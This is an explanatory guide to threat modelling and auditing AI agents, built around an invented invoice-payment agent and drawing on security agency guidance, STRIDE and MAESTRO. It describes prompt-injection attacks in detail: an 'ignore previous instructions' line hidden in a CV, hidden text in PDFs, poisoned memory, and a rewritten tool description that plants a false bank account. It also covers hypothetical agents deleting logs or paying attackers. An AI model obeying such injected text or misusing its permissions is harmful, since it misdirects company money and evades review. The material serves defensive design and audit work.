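# Threat modelling for AI agents and the evidence auditors ask for

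## What an agent, a threat model and an audit are

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, data and memory so that it can choose and carry out actions with little human intervention. A threat model is a structured account of what a system consists of, what could go wrong with it, what its owners do about that, and what risk remains. In an audit, an independent person checks whether the owners' claims about the system are true. Threat modelling and auditing are older than language models, and most of their vocabulary applies to agents, but a few of their assumptions do not. In US federal documents, AI now often appears as "super intelligence" or "SI", following an executive order of 29 September 2026. The order gives the new term the same statutory meaning as the old one, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

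One invented example is an invoice agent that handles supplier bills for a company. It reads supplier emails with PDF attachments, looks up purchase orders in a database, keeps notes in a memory store, calls a third-party currency tool, and schedules payments through a payment interface. A person approves every payment above €5,000.

### The parts of an agent and the loop it runs

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes the parts of an agent. The language model is at the centre. It takes in text and produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The developer's instructions, which set out the task and the rules, are also text. Tools are functions in other software that the model can request, such as a database lookup or a payment order. Data sources supply material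 from outside, and memory keeps notes from one task to the next, for instance that a supplier changed its bank account in March.

The agent also needs credentials, the secret keys or tokens that prove its identity to the database and the payment interface. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that attackers can steal these when an organisation never changes them, shares them among several agents or protects them poorly. Some agents can start sub-agents to do part of a job. The invoice agent might start one that only extracts figures from PDFs.

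A model cannot pay anyone on its own. Ordinary software around it, which engineers call the harness, carries out the model's requests. When an email arrives, the harness assembles one long text from the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, any relevant notes from memory, and the email with its attachment. The model continues this text, perhaps with a request in a fixed format to look up a purchase order. The harness recognises the request, runs the lookup with the agent's credentials and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from the longer text and may make another request, such as converting dollars to euros. This cycle repeats until the model produces a closing message or the harness reaches a limit.

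Each turn of the loop can bring in text that somebody outside the company wrote. The currency tool should return a number, but nothing in the loop itself stops it from returning a paragraph of instructions. Mistakes also carry over between turns, so if the model misreads a total on the first turn, every later turn starts from the wrong figure.

### Prompt injection

A person reading the assembled text would see at once that the developer wrote one part and a supplier wrote another, but the model receives it all as a single sequence of tokens and computes a likely continuation. Developers can put labels around the supplier's part, and training can make a model more likely to treat labelled text as data only, but the labels are also tokens in that sequence.

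Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in content an agent reads, which the agent then follows as if its operator had given them. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate, without access to the system, hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. A supplier could do the same to the invoice agent with white text on a white page.

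Programs that use databases can have a similar fault. They query the database in a language called SQL, and a carelessly written program pastes whatever a visitor types into a web form straight into its query. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can then read or change the whole database. Parameterised queries fix this by keeping the command separate from the visitor's text, so the database engine can never run that text as a command. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that current language models have no equivalent fix, because a database engine handles commands and data differently, whereas inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'".

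Developers can partly defend against prompt injection by running detectors for injection attempts, training models to give priority to instructions over anything in the data, or marking the data more clearly. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can keep rewording an attack. He thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection fully. On that view it belongs under residual risk, the risk that remains after an organisation has put its controls in place and that a named person accepts. A control is a technical or organisational measure meant to reduce a stated risk. He also suggests judging the size of the danger by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. With the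 invoice agent's tools, an attacker could schedule any number of payments of up to €5,000 without human review.

### The confused deputy

The underlying fault takes its name from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells what Hardy called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write to a directory called SYSX so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the company's billing file, which happened to be in SYSX. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

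The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the user's behalf. This made the compiler a confused deputy, a component tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy attributed the problem to "authority stemming from two sources", the compiler's owner and its user, and the compiler had no way to indicate which authority it was using. The engineers first added a command for switching between the two authorities, but they soon encountered programs that needed more than two. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would not have a capability for it.

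The invoice agent is in the same position as the compiler, because it has the company's authority to schedule payments and reads text from suppliers who don't. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", and a comparison with Tymshare supports him. Hardy's compiler used separate code for the statistics and the user's output, so an engineer could attach a different authority to each. A model has no separate code for the supplier's wishes, so engineers who want that separation have to build it outside the model.

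The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe a hypothetical example in a purchasing department. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The organisation is slow to notice because, in the logs, a trusted agent appears to be doing its normal work.

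### Threat modelling and STRIDE

Threat modelling is a way to find such faults on paper, preferably before anyone builds the system. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) organises the work around four questions. To answer "What are we working on?", the team draws the invoice agent with its mailbox, database, memory and payment interface. For "What can go wrong?", it lists threats, including the hidden text in the PDF. For "What are we going to do about it?", it assigns a control to each threat or records that somebody accepts the risk. The last question is whether "we" did a good job, which the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* softens to a "good enough" job. That wording suits agents better, given what David C expects of prompt injection.

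The team marks trust boundaries on the drawing. These are the points where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust. The supplier's email and the currency tool's reply each cross one on the way in. Agents make this step harder. According to *Taking Maestro in Stride*, an article from the security consultancy Bishop Fox, an agent can be a process, a data store and an actor at once, trusted in one exchange and potentially hostile in another. There should also be a boundary between the developer's instructions and the supplier's words, but it would have to run inside the model, where nothing enforces it.

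The best-known aid for listing threats is STRIDE, a checklist of six types. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) set it out for Microsoft's product teams in an internal journal. According to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, outsiders could not read the paper for more than a decade. The paper distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. A threat is any event, "malicious or otherwise", that could harm the system. A vulnerability is the weakness that makes the event possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit that weakness. For the invoice agent, payment of a false bill is a threat, the single channel for instructions and data is a vulnerability, and sending the doctored PDF is an attack. An honest supplier's misprint could also lead the agent to pay a false bill, without any attack.

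The examples here all come from their paper and concern ordinary software.

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone passes as another user or system | A web page imitates a log-on screen and collects the passwords that people type |
| Tampering | Someone changes data without permission | An intruder alters data as it crosses a network |
| Repudiation | Someone acts and can later deny it for lack of proof | A user denies having sent a message that carried no signature |
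| Information disclosure | Someone sees data they have no right to see | An eavesdropper reads unencrypted network traffic |
| Denial of service | A system becomes unavailable or unusable | One process takes up all the processor's time |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains rights beyond their own | A user joins the administrators' group because the system does not check who may change its membership |

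Microsoft's blog post *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* acknowledges that STRIDE's threat types overlap, since an attacker who gains an administrator's rights may then tamper with data. The overlap does little harm in a checklist, because listing a threat twice is less harmful than missing it. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calls STRIDE a de facto baseline but judges it insufficient for the risks of generative AI. Several groups have adapted STRIDE or proposed alternatives.

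### What an audit tests

Kohnfelder and Garg ended with some threats that software could not fully address, such as a rogue administrator, and said that these called for policies and procedures. A procedure works only if people follow it, and outsiders need an audit to find out whether they do.

An audit starts from a claim, for instance that no payment above €5,000 leaves the company unless a person has approved it. The claim rests on a control, which here is a payment interface that holds every larger payment until a named employee releases it. The evidence is whatever shows the control operating, such as the interface's settings and the approval records. The auditor, who neither built the control nor runs it, tests the claim against the evidence. She might get the full list of payments from the bank, pick forty above the threshold, and check that each has an approval with a name and a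 time earlier than the payment. She uses the bank's list because one from the accounts department could omit the payments that went wrong.

A control can pass this test and still be badly designed. Suppose a false invoice for €9,000 leads the agent to schedule two payments of €4,500. The interface works as intended, and nobody reviews either payment. Auditors distinguish this design failure from a failure of operating effectiveness, in which a control does not work for some or all of a period. For example, the company might fix the rule so that it adds up payments to the same supplier, but an administrator might then switch it off for two weeks in August to clear a backlog. An auditor who inspected the settings in September would find a sound control, while one who sampled payments from the whole year would have a fair chance of finding the gap.

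External auditors, customers' security reviewers and regulators all ask for such evidence, but they differ in what they can demand. An external auditor works for an independent firm, usually paid by the company under audit, and tests against published criteria so that others can rely on the result. That result may be an attestation, which is an accountant's opinion on an organisation's claims (such as a SOC 2 report), or a certification, which is a body's finding that the organisation meets a standard, such as an ISO standard. A customer's security reviewer works for the buyer and is concerned with the buyer's data and money; the reviewer's leverage is the contract or the option of not signing it. A regulator acts under a statute to determine whether the company has met its legal duties, and can compel answers and often impose penalties. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent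 Goes Off-Script*, in October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and two other federal agencies recommended independent external auditors, among other measures, for organisations that train or evaluate agents.

An auditor has to be careful about where evidence about an agent comes from. The invoice agent will give a fluent explanation if asked why it scheduled a payment, but the explanation comes from the same model, and the text that corrupted the payment may have corrupted the explanation too. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, advises readers to treat an agent's account of itself as "just a claim, not evidence" and to rely on logs that the receiving systems write. The advice comes from a vendor, but an auditor would say the same of any employee who kept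 the only record of his own work. The payment interface's log shows that the invoice agent requested the payment with valid credentials, but this is also true in a confused-deputy attack. To find out whose words led to the request, the auditor also needs the email and the attachment as the model received them.

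## Setting the scope and drawing the agent's data flows

An auditor cannot choose what to test until she knows what the agent consists of and which parts the company answers for. The work therefore starts with a short inventory entry that lists the basic facts about the agent and a short data flow diagram that shows how text and requests move through it. Both are also useful in an emergency. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2026) advises companies to pick one AI system and write down its identities, data flows and failure modes before anything goes wrong. Saul, who manages the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers respond to security incidents, believes a company that cannot describe these things has no governance over the system.

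### The inventory entry

For the invoice agent, the entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of accounts payable, by name |
| Purpose | Match invoices to purchase orders and schedule payments; never create or change a purchase order |
| Model and version | A vendor's hosted model, with its full version number |
| Instructions | The current version of the developer's text, with its date and approver |
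| Tools | Purchase-order lookup, memory, currency conversion, payment scheduling |
| Credentials | One each for the mailbox, database, memory store, currency tool and payment interface, all issued to the agent itself |
| Data reached | Supplier emails and attachments, purchase orders, bank details, notes from earlier tasks |
| Who may start it | Anyone who can send an email to the invoices address |
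| Who can stop it | The finance duty manager, who can revoke the payment credential and freeze scheduled payments |

An incoming email triggers every run, so anyone with the address can start the agent. The line about who may start it is therefore incomplete if the accounts department lists only itself. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors give a hypothetical example of what can happen when nobody considers who can start an agent. An insider with no special rights asks an agent that installs software patches to apply one and, "while you are at it", clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, regardless of who asks.

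The line about stopping the agent also needs thought. Saul warns that companies tend to improvise at this point and can do more damage than the attacker. If somebody switches off the invoice agent at noon, the payments it scheduled that morning still go out. The duty manager needs the means to freeze those payments, and the authority to do so even though some honest suppliers will be paid late.

Each tool should have its own entry. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that every tool declare its scope, inputs, outputs, side effects and risk level. The payment tool's side effect is that money leaves the company. The currency tool changes nothing in the company's systems, but its operator learns the amounts.

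Saul finds that the accounts and keys AI systems create are often missing from inventories. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend comparing the register of agents with the agents actually running, and denying access to any unregistered agent. One way to do this is to check the payment interface's log against the inventory. If a credential appears in the log but not in the inventory, somebody may have connected an agent without registering it.

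The entry should also state what the threat model leaves out, as agentic-threat-modeling's *Templates* says of any assessment. The templates are part of a community playbook based on a guide by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, and are not a formal standard. For the invoice agent, the bank's internal systems and the model's training are out of scope, but everything the company sends to the bank or the model vendor is in scope.

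### The parts of the diagram

A data flow diagram shows a system as outside parties, processes, data stores and the flows between them. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes the diagram as a simplified view with just enough detail to understand where an attacker could get in, and recommends labelling each arrow with the type of data and the protocol that carries it.

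The outside parties for the invoice agent are the suppliers, the bank, the model's vendor, the currency tool's operator, the agent's developer, the purchasing staff and the employee who approves payments. The processes are the harness, the model, the payment interface and a sub-agent that extracts figures from PDFs. The data stores are the mailbox, the purchase-order database, the memory store, the log, and a file of the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions. The harness and the model need separate boxes because the harness holds the credentials and runs on the company's servers, while the model runs on the vendor's.

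### Marking boundaries by who can write the text

Threat modellers usually group the parts of a system into zones and mark a trust boundary wherever a flow passes between zones. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) does this for a healthcare system with eight zones. It treats every flow between zones as a possible attack path and assumes that flows within a zone are secure, because the parts trust each other. If the invoice agent's model put the company's own network in a single zone, flows between the mailbox, the memory store and the database would be assumed secure, even though all three can hold text that a supplier wrote.

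For agents, a better rule is to place trust boundaries according to who wrote the text. For each flow, the team lists everyone who can write any part of the text, including people whose words arrive through another component. It marks a trust boundary if anyone on the list lacks the authority to direct the component that receives the text. The rule follows from the confused deputy problem, in which harm comes from letting one party's words direct the use of another party's authority. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal study of agents, supports this approach. It describes the most principled defences against prompt injection as those that classify data by source instead of inspecting its content.

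| Flow | What it carries | Who can write the text | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier to harness, through the mailbox | Email with a PDF | Anyone who has the address | Yes |
| Instruction file to harness | Developer's instructions | The developer | No |
| Currency tool's operator to instruction file | Description of the tool | The operator | Yes |
| Memory to harness | Notes from earlier tasks | The model and, through it, past suppliers | Yes |
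| Harness to model | The assembled text | Everyone whose text the harness has collected | Yes |
| Model to harness | Tool requests and closing message | The model and, through it, all of those people | Yes |
| Harness to sub-agent | A PDF | The supplier | Yes |
| Sub-agent to harness | Extracted figures | The sub-agent and, through it, the supplier | Yes |
| Harness to database | An order number | The model and, through it, the supplier | Yes |
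| Database to harness | The purchase order | Purchasing staff, and suppliers if staff paste in their quotations | Yes |
| Harness to currency tool | An amount and two currency codes | The model and, through it, the supplier | Yes |
| Currency tool to harness | The converted amount | The tool's operator | Yes |
| Harness to memory | A new note | The model and, through it, the supplier | Yes |
| Harness to payment interface | Payee, account, amount and date | The model and, through it, the supplier | Yes |
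| Payment interface to harness | Confirmation or error | The interface's developers | No, unless an error repeats text from the request |
| Payment interface to approver | Details of a payment above €5,000 | The model and, through it, the supplier | Yes |
| Approver to payment interface | Release or refusal | The approver | No |
| Payment interface to bank | The payment order | The model and, through it, the supplier | Yes |
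| Harness and payment interface to log | A record of each step | Everyone whose text the record quotes | Yes |

The rule marks all but three of these flows, so the team learns little from the mark alone. It is more useful to look at who writes to each flow and what the receiving part can do. Supplier text in a payment request can move money, while the same text in the log can at worst mislead whoever reads it. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) similarly defines boundaries as the places where untrusted data meets a privileged operation. Its list includes the code that assembles the prompt and the code that writes to memory, both of which many teams would regard as routine internal code.

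Some supplier text has to cross these boundaries because the amount to pay comes from the supplier's invoice. *The LLMbda Calculus* warns that deliberate exceptions to this kind of separation are hard to audit, so the team should record which items it lets through, perhaps the invoice number, amount and currency.

The authorship rule identifies where instructions can enter but not where data can leak. The currency tool needs only an amount and two codes, but the model could also send it the supplier's name and bank account. *ToolMinimize* (2026) calls the boundary between agent and tool "semi-trusted", because the tool's operator is a separate organisation with its own data policies, and notes that a single request may trigger 5 to 20 tool calls. The team should therefore also list who can read each flow that leaves the company. The rule does not replace ordinary identity checks either. Only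 the approver should be able to release a large payment, and the payment interface still has to verify her identity.

### Where agents break the notation

The notation works well enough for a simple agent. Bishop Fox considers a flight-booking agent that only passes requests between an employee and an internal database, and finds that replacing it with an ordinary program would not materially change the threats. The notation works less well once the agent can call outside services and choose its own steps.

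The model doesn't fit a single symbol in a data flow diagram. In the invoice agent, it is a process when it reads a total from a PDF and an actor when it initiates a payment request. It is also a data store, because a supplier's sentence from the first turn is still in its context on the ninth. One workable approach is to draw the model as a process, draw its context beside it as a data store, and list the agent among the actors with its own identity.

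Arrows from tools are misleading too, because a tool's reply can contain instructions as well as data. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors also note that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. The currency tool's operator can therefore influence the agent before the agent calls the tool, so the tool's description has a row in the table.

*Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes an assistant that saves its conversations to long-term memory, so one successful injection can affect every later session. A diagram of a single later session would show a clean email going in and a bad payment coming out, but not the injection that caused the payment. The diagram therefore needs arrows to and from the memory store, with a note of how long entries last.

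The order of the steps isn't fixed either. A programmer normally decides which function calls which, but Leath and Huang argue that an agent's trust boundaries depend on what the model does at run time. *ATrust* (2026) builds a defence on a similar idea. Each run starts with only the user's request trusted, and a trained component then admits pieces of outside content as the task needs them. This suits a personal assistant better than the invoice agent, whose runs start with a supplier's email. It is safer to draw every route the harness permits. If the model is allowed to schedule a payment straight after reading the currency tool's reply, the diagram should include that route even though nobody intended it.

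Sub-agents may not exist yet when the team draws the data flows, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors note that operators cannot always see agents starting them. The team can draw one box for each permitted kind of sub-agent and list the most it may receive and do. The PDF sub-agent, for example, may receive one attachment and use no tools. An investigator can then recognise when a sub-agent exceeds those limits. The OWASP-derived playbook advises documenting every channel between agents as a boundary crossing, even when both agents run in the same deployment.

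### Parts the operator cannot see

The company cannot inspect the vendor's servers, the model's training or the currency tool's code. It still draws these parts on the diagram as closed boxes and lists its assumptions about them. Under the template in agentic-threat-modeling, each assumption must be a claim that somebody could prove false, so "the system is mostly secure" does not qualify. Each claim also needs a reason, the consequence if it is wrong, a way to check it and a status.

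| Assumption | Reason | If it is wrong | Check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor runs the listed model version until the company changes it | Vendor's documentation | Earlier test results no longer describe the agent | Record the version reported with each reply; rerun a fixed set of invoices weekly | Unvalidated |
| The vendor deletes invoice text within 30 days | Contract | A break-in at the vendor exposes suppliers' bank details | Obtain an independent audit report | Unvalidated |
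| The model receives only a number from the currency tool | The harness discards any other reply | The tool's operator can give the model instructions | Read the code and send a false reply | Validated |

The company could stop relying on the vendor for the third assumption because its own software sits between the tool and the model. It can't do the same for the vendor's deletion of old text, so it has to rely on outside evidence. agentic-threat-modeling's *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* has the team count a protection as merely planned when nobody can read the source code, unless the vendor supplies an attestation or a third party's audit report. The playbook also treats an unchecked assumption with serious consequences as a risk in its own right, so deletion at the vendor would appear in the risk register as well as in this table.

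The list should also specify who holds which records. If a vendor hosts the whole agent, the vendor keeps the step-by-step trace, as the TechRadar piece points out, while the customer keeps the logs of its own identity, cloud and data systems. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop on AI incidents asked for clear responsibilities across vendors. A company that waits until an incident to address this may find that it has no right to see the trace.

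### Three drawing errors

The most common shortcut is to draw a single box labelled "AI", with an arrow in from the supplier and an arrow out to the bank. This hides how a sentence in a PDF becomes a payment request, and it leaves nowhere to mark the check between the model's request and the harness that carries it out. *SoK* (2026), a study of attacks on agents, treats the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs checking before anything runs it. Diagrams generated from source code can have the same gap. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) reports that CodeQL and Semgrep, two established tools for tracing untrusted data through a program, treat a model's reply as opaque and lose any flow that passes through it. A single box can hide many data flows. The scanner Leath and Huang built counted 169 of them, between 24 assets, in an assistant with five tools.

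Teams also leave out memory, often because they think of it as part of the model. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) separates an agent's state into the text currently in front of the model, caches, retrieved documents and long-term memory, which teams can use as a checklist. Teams that leave out memory miss delayed attacks. For example, in March an attacker posing as a supplier writes that the supplier's bank account has changed, and the agent saves the new details to memory. In June the real supplier sends a genuine invoice, and the agent pays it into the attacker's account. An investigator who looks only at the June email will find nothing wrong.

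Inherited user credentials are harder to spot. Suppose the clerk who set up the invoice agent let it run under her login. The diagram shows the clerk connected to the database and the payment interface, and every arrow looks legitimate. But the agent now has all her rights, including any she never uses for invoices. ADAPT's *Agentic AI will break security models built for human users* warns that a finance agent with inherited write access could alter supplier records after reading a compromised input. If the clerk is also an approver, the agent can release its own payments above €5,000, and the log will show that she released them. The diagram should give the agent its own identity and a separate arrow for each credential. The limits on each credential are decided when the threats are ranked.

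### When to reopen the diagram

Leath and Huang see the gradual drift between a system and its threat model as the main problem. A developer adds a tool, somebody else edits the instructions to improve performance, and the diagram is out of date. They propose software that compares the threat model before and after each code change and shows the developer only the differences. They are describing their own product, but a team can get much of the benefit by keeping the diagram beside the code and rejecting any change to the agent that neither updates the diagram nor gives a reason for leaving it as it is.

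A new tool adds data flows to the diagram as well as a box. The invoice agent has four tools, and text from any of them can reach any other through the model. A fifth tool therefore adds eight routes, four from the existing tools and four to them, in addition to its own exchange with the harness.

A new model version does not change the data flow diagram, but every assumption about how the model behaves needs to be checked again. The company may not notice the change unless it records the model version with each reply. A new data source requires reviewing the column that lists who can write to each source. For example, if the company gives the agent access to a shared folder of contracts, everyone who can save a file there can get text to the model.

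agentic-threat-modeling adds security incidents, near-misses and new regulations to the list, along with a review at least every quarter. The regular review matters because some changes happen outside the company. The currency tool's operator can rewrite the tool's description on any afternoon, and nothing in the company's own code will have changed.

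## Listing the threats: STRIDE and the methods made for agents

Once the diagram is finished, the team goes through it symbol by symbol and writes down what could go wrong. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues explain that STRIDE users usually work from a chart that links each kind of symbol to certain threat types. In the common version, processes are linked to all six types, outside parties to spoofing and repudiation, and data flows and data stores to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service.

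The chart suits ordinary software, where programs act on stored records in ways that a programmer fixed in advance. But a note in the invoice agent's memory can influence how the agent uses its payment credential. A data store can therefore lead to elevation of privilege, a threat the chart does not list for data stores. The team should consider all six threat types for the mailbox, the database, the memory store and the instruction file.

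### STRIDE applied to the invoice agent

| Type | Threat | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A stranger writes from a look-alike address and copies a real supplier's logo and order number | Supplier to harness |
| Tampering | A clerk pastes a supplier's quotation into a purchase order, and a sentence in it changes how the agent matches later invoices | Database to harness |
| Repudiation | An employee emails the agent to bring a payment forward and later denies it; the payment log names only the agent | Payment interface to log |
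| Information disclosure | The currency tool's operator rewrites the tool's description so that it asks for the supplier's name and agreed price, and the agent sends them | Harness to currency tool |
| Denial of service | A stranger emails hundreds of very long PDFs, and genuine invoices go unpaid while the bill for the model climbs | Supplier to harness |
| Elevation of privilege | A line in a PDF leads the agent to schedule a payment that no purchase order supports | Harness to payment interface |

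The usual defences work less well against some of these threats, even though the threats look familiar. An impostor normally has to get past a log-in, but anyone can write a paragraph in an email that begins "Note from the finance director" without needing the director's password. Checks on the sender's address can catch the look-alike supplier, but not a genuine supplier who writes part of a document in somebody else's name.

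Integrity checks, which normally detect tampering, would miss the table's example. The clerk had permission to paste the quotation, and the purchase order is exactly as she left it, but the agent's behaviour has changed. The leak through the currency tool is equally hard to see on the network, because the agent sends an approved service a well-formed request that contains too much information.

Denial of service becomes cheaper for the attacker, who can send a long PDF for almost nothing while the company pays for every token the model reads. Elevation of privilege takes the form of a confused deputy, in which the attacker gets the agent to misuse permissions it already has. The attacker gains no account, and no new right appears in any permissions table.

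STRIDE has no letter for prompt injection because its six types describe effects, and injection is a cause. It can lead to the false payment, the leak to the currency tool and the altered matching. A team that records all of this as a single entry, "prompt injection", may assign one filter to it and stop there. If the team lists each effect separately, with injection as a cause, it still has to say what limits a false payment when the filter fails.

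### STRIDE-AI and ASTRIDE

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) keeps the six letters but gives each type of threat a new meaning for AI systems. The last column of the table applies this version to the invoice agent.

| Type | In STRIDE-AI | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A service poses as a trusted model and collects what users send | Someone changes the model's address in the harness's settings, and every invoice goes to a stranger's server |
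| Tampering | An attacker poisons the training data or the model | The vendor trains the model, so the company can only ask for evidence |
| Repudiation | Nobody can trace an output back to its source | Applies directly |
| Information disclosure | An attacker recovers training data through repeated queries | Matters only if the company's invoices enter a model's training |
| Denial of service | Inputs consume unusual amounts of computing | Applies directly |
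| Elevation of privilege | A prompt gets the model past its safety training | Misses the main threat |

The last row of the table fits agents poorly. Safety training is meant to stop a model from producing harmful content, but a bank transfer to a supplier is not harmful content, so the invoice agent can pay the wrong person without breaking any rule the vendor trained into it. A team that adopts this table should keep the original meaning of elevation of privilege alongside the new one.

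The procedure has four steps. First, the team maps the data flows from the first input to the model's output and marks "probabilistic trust boundaries", where a part's behaviour is likely rather than certain. Second, it goes through the six threat types at each boundary. Third, it draws attack trees, diagrams that start from an attacker's aim and branch into the ways of reaching it. Fourth, it uses a risk score to choose controls.

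Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried the method on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. They wrote 50 hostile prompts and ran each one three times. They counted an attack as successful if the model left its assigned topic, revealed its instructions or produced forbidden content. About 80% of the attacks succeeded. The success rate fell to 15% after the researchers stripped markup from retrieved documents and placed each email between labels.

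This trial tested two defences and provides little evidence about the method that led to them. Nobody applied plain STRIDE to the same chatbot to see whether it would also have pointed to the emails. David C's doubts about marking data also apply to the labels. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz call the single sandbox trial a primary limitation and warn that the risk scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgement.

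Mauri and Damiani had already published a different method called STRIDE-AI in 2021, for machine-learning systems in general. According to Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, the analyst starts from the assets at each stage of a model's life, such as collected data and the trained model, works out how each can fail, and derives the threats from those failures. This method suits a company that trains its own models. An auditor who reads "we used STRIDE-AI" should ask which of the two methods was used.

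*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps STRIDE's six threat types and adds a seventh, "A", for attacks specific to AI agents. These include prompt injection, poisoned context, unsafe tool calls and subverted reasoning. The paper's larger aim is to automate the analysis. A user submits a picture of the system, such as a data flow diagram. Three models that can read images each list the threats they find, with the affected component and a suggested control. Another language model then merges the lists.

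The evidence for the tool is thin. Bandara and colleagues trained the image models on about 1,200 software-generated diagrams. They show a few sample outputs and the training curves, in which they see signs of overfitting (a model learning its training examples too closely). In one sample output, a model found only prompt injection before training, but afterwards also found context poisoning and unsafe tool calls. They conclude that ASTRIDE "significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification", but report no accuracy figures or comparison with human analysts.

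A tool of this kind also carries over every mistake in the drawing. If the team left out the memory store, the models can't examine it. For now, the tool is best used as a second check, after the team has made its own list of threats. The team then looks into anything the tool found that people missed.

### MAESTRO's seven layers

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome) organises the search for threats by part of the system instead of by type of threat. It divides an agent and its surroundings into seven layers and lists typical threats for each. Huang (2025) introduced it in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security guidance.

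| Layer | In the invoice agent | A threat to look for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The vendor's hosted model | A hidden trigger makes the model behave differently when a certain phrase appears |
| 2. Data operations | The purchase-order database and the memory store | Someone alters stored bank details |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The harness and the libraries it uses | A library contains malicious code |
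| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The company's servers | An intruder moves from another server to the one that holds the payment credential |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | The log and the weekly test invoices | Someone feeds false data to the monitoring so that bad payments look normal |
| 6. Security and compliance | Access controls and the €5,000 rule | An attacker gets past an AI tool that screens for fraud, if the company has one |
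| 7. Agent ecosystem | The currency tool and any agents that suppliers use | A tool's description misstates what the tool does |

Huang sets out six steps. The team breaks the system down into the layers, lists the threats in each, and looks for threats that pass from one layer to another. It then judges likelihood and impact, plans the controls, and puts them in place and keeps monitoring. The last three steps resemble those in any risk process, so MAESTRO's additions are mostly in the first three.

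A team that copied Huang's list for layer 6 would write nothing about the approval rule, because most of the entries concern AI systems that do security work, and the invoice agent has no such systems. Prompt injection appears in none of the seven layer lists. Huang introduces it later, as a threat to conversational agents with few constraints. The nearest entries are manipulation of an agent's goals and misuse of its tools, both in layer 7.

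People also disagree about which layer a threat belongs in. Bishop Fox puts an agent with excessive permissions in layer 6 in one example and in layer 4 in another. The placement matters to anyone comparing how many threats two companies found in layer 4, but it makes little difference to a team that uses the layers as prompts for finding threats.

*Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang and Habler, 2025) contains a finished list of threats to A2A, a protocol through which agents from different companies exchange tasks. Each entry gives the threat, the weakness behind it, how an attacker would exploit that weakness, the risk and the controls. In one entry, an attacker sets up a server and passes it off as a trusted company's. The weakness is that agents identify servers by a public description file, which the attacker can fake. Many of the entries would fit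 STRIDE unchanged. Impersonating an agent is spoofing, flooding a server is denial of service, and altering logs helps someone deny what they did, which STRIDE calls repudiation.

### A threat that crosses layers

In Huang's example of a threat that crosses layers, an attacker uses a flaw in the infrastructure to reach a running agent and puts false data into the agent's data store, which corrupts the next update of the model. This attack works only if the company updates its own model from that data. The invoice agent's owner does not, but a different attack across layers could cost it money.

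Suppose the currency tool's operator, or someone who has broken into its servers, edits the tool's description (layer 7) to request the supplier's name with each conversion, and the agent sends it. After a month the attacker knows the company's foreign suppliers and edits the description again to say that one of them has changed its bank account and that agents should keep a note of this. The harness loads the description at the start of the next run (layer 3), the model treats it as an instruction (layer 1), and the false account number goes into memory (layer 2). The agent then pays the real supplier's next invoice, for €3,200, into the attacker's account. The log shows a genuine invoice, a matching order and a valid credential (layer 5).

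The harness still discarded every reply from the currency tool that was not a number, but the attack came in through the description.

A team using STRIDE on a good diagram could find every link in this chain, but it would probably record them as separate entries, such as an overlong request to the currency tool, an unreviewed description and a false note in memory. Each looks minor and is a different person's responsibility. Huang's third step requires someone to connect them, as would an attack tree.

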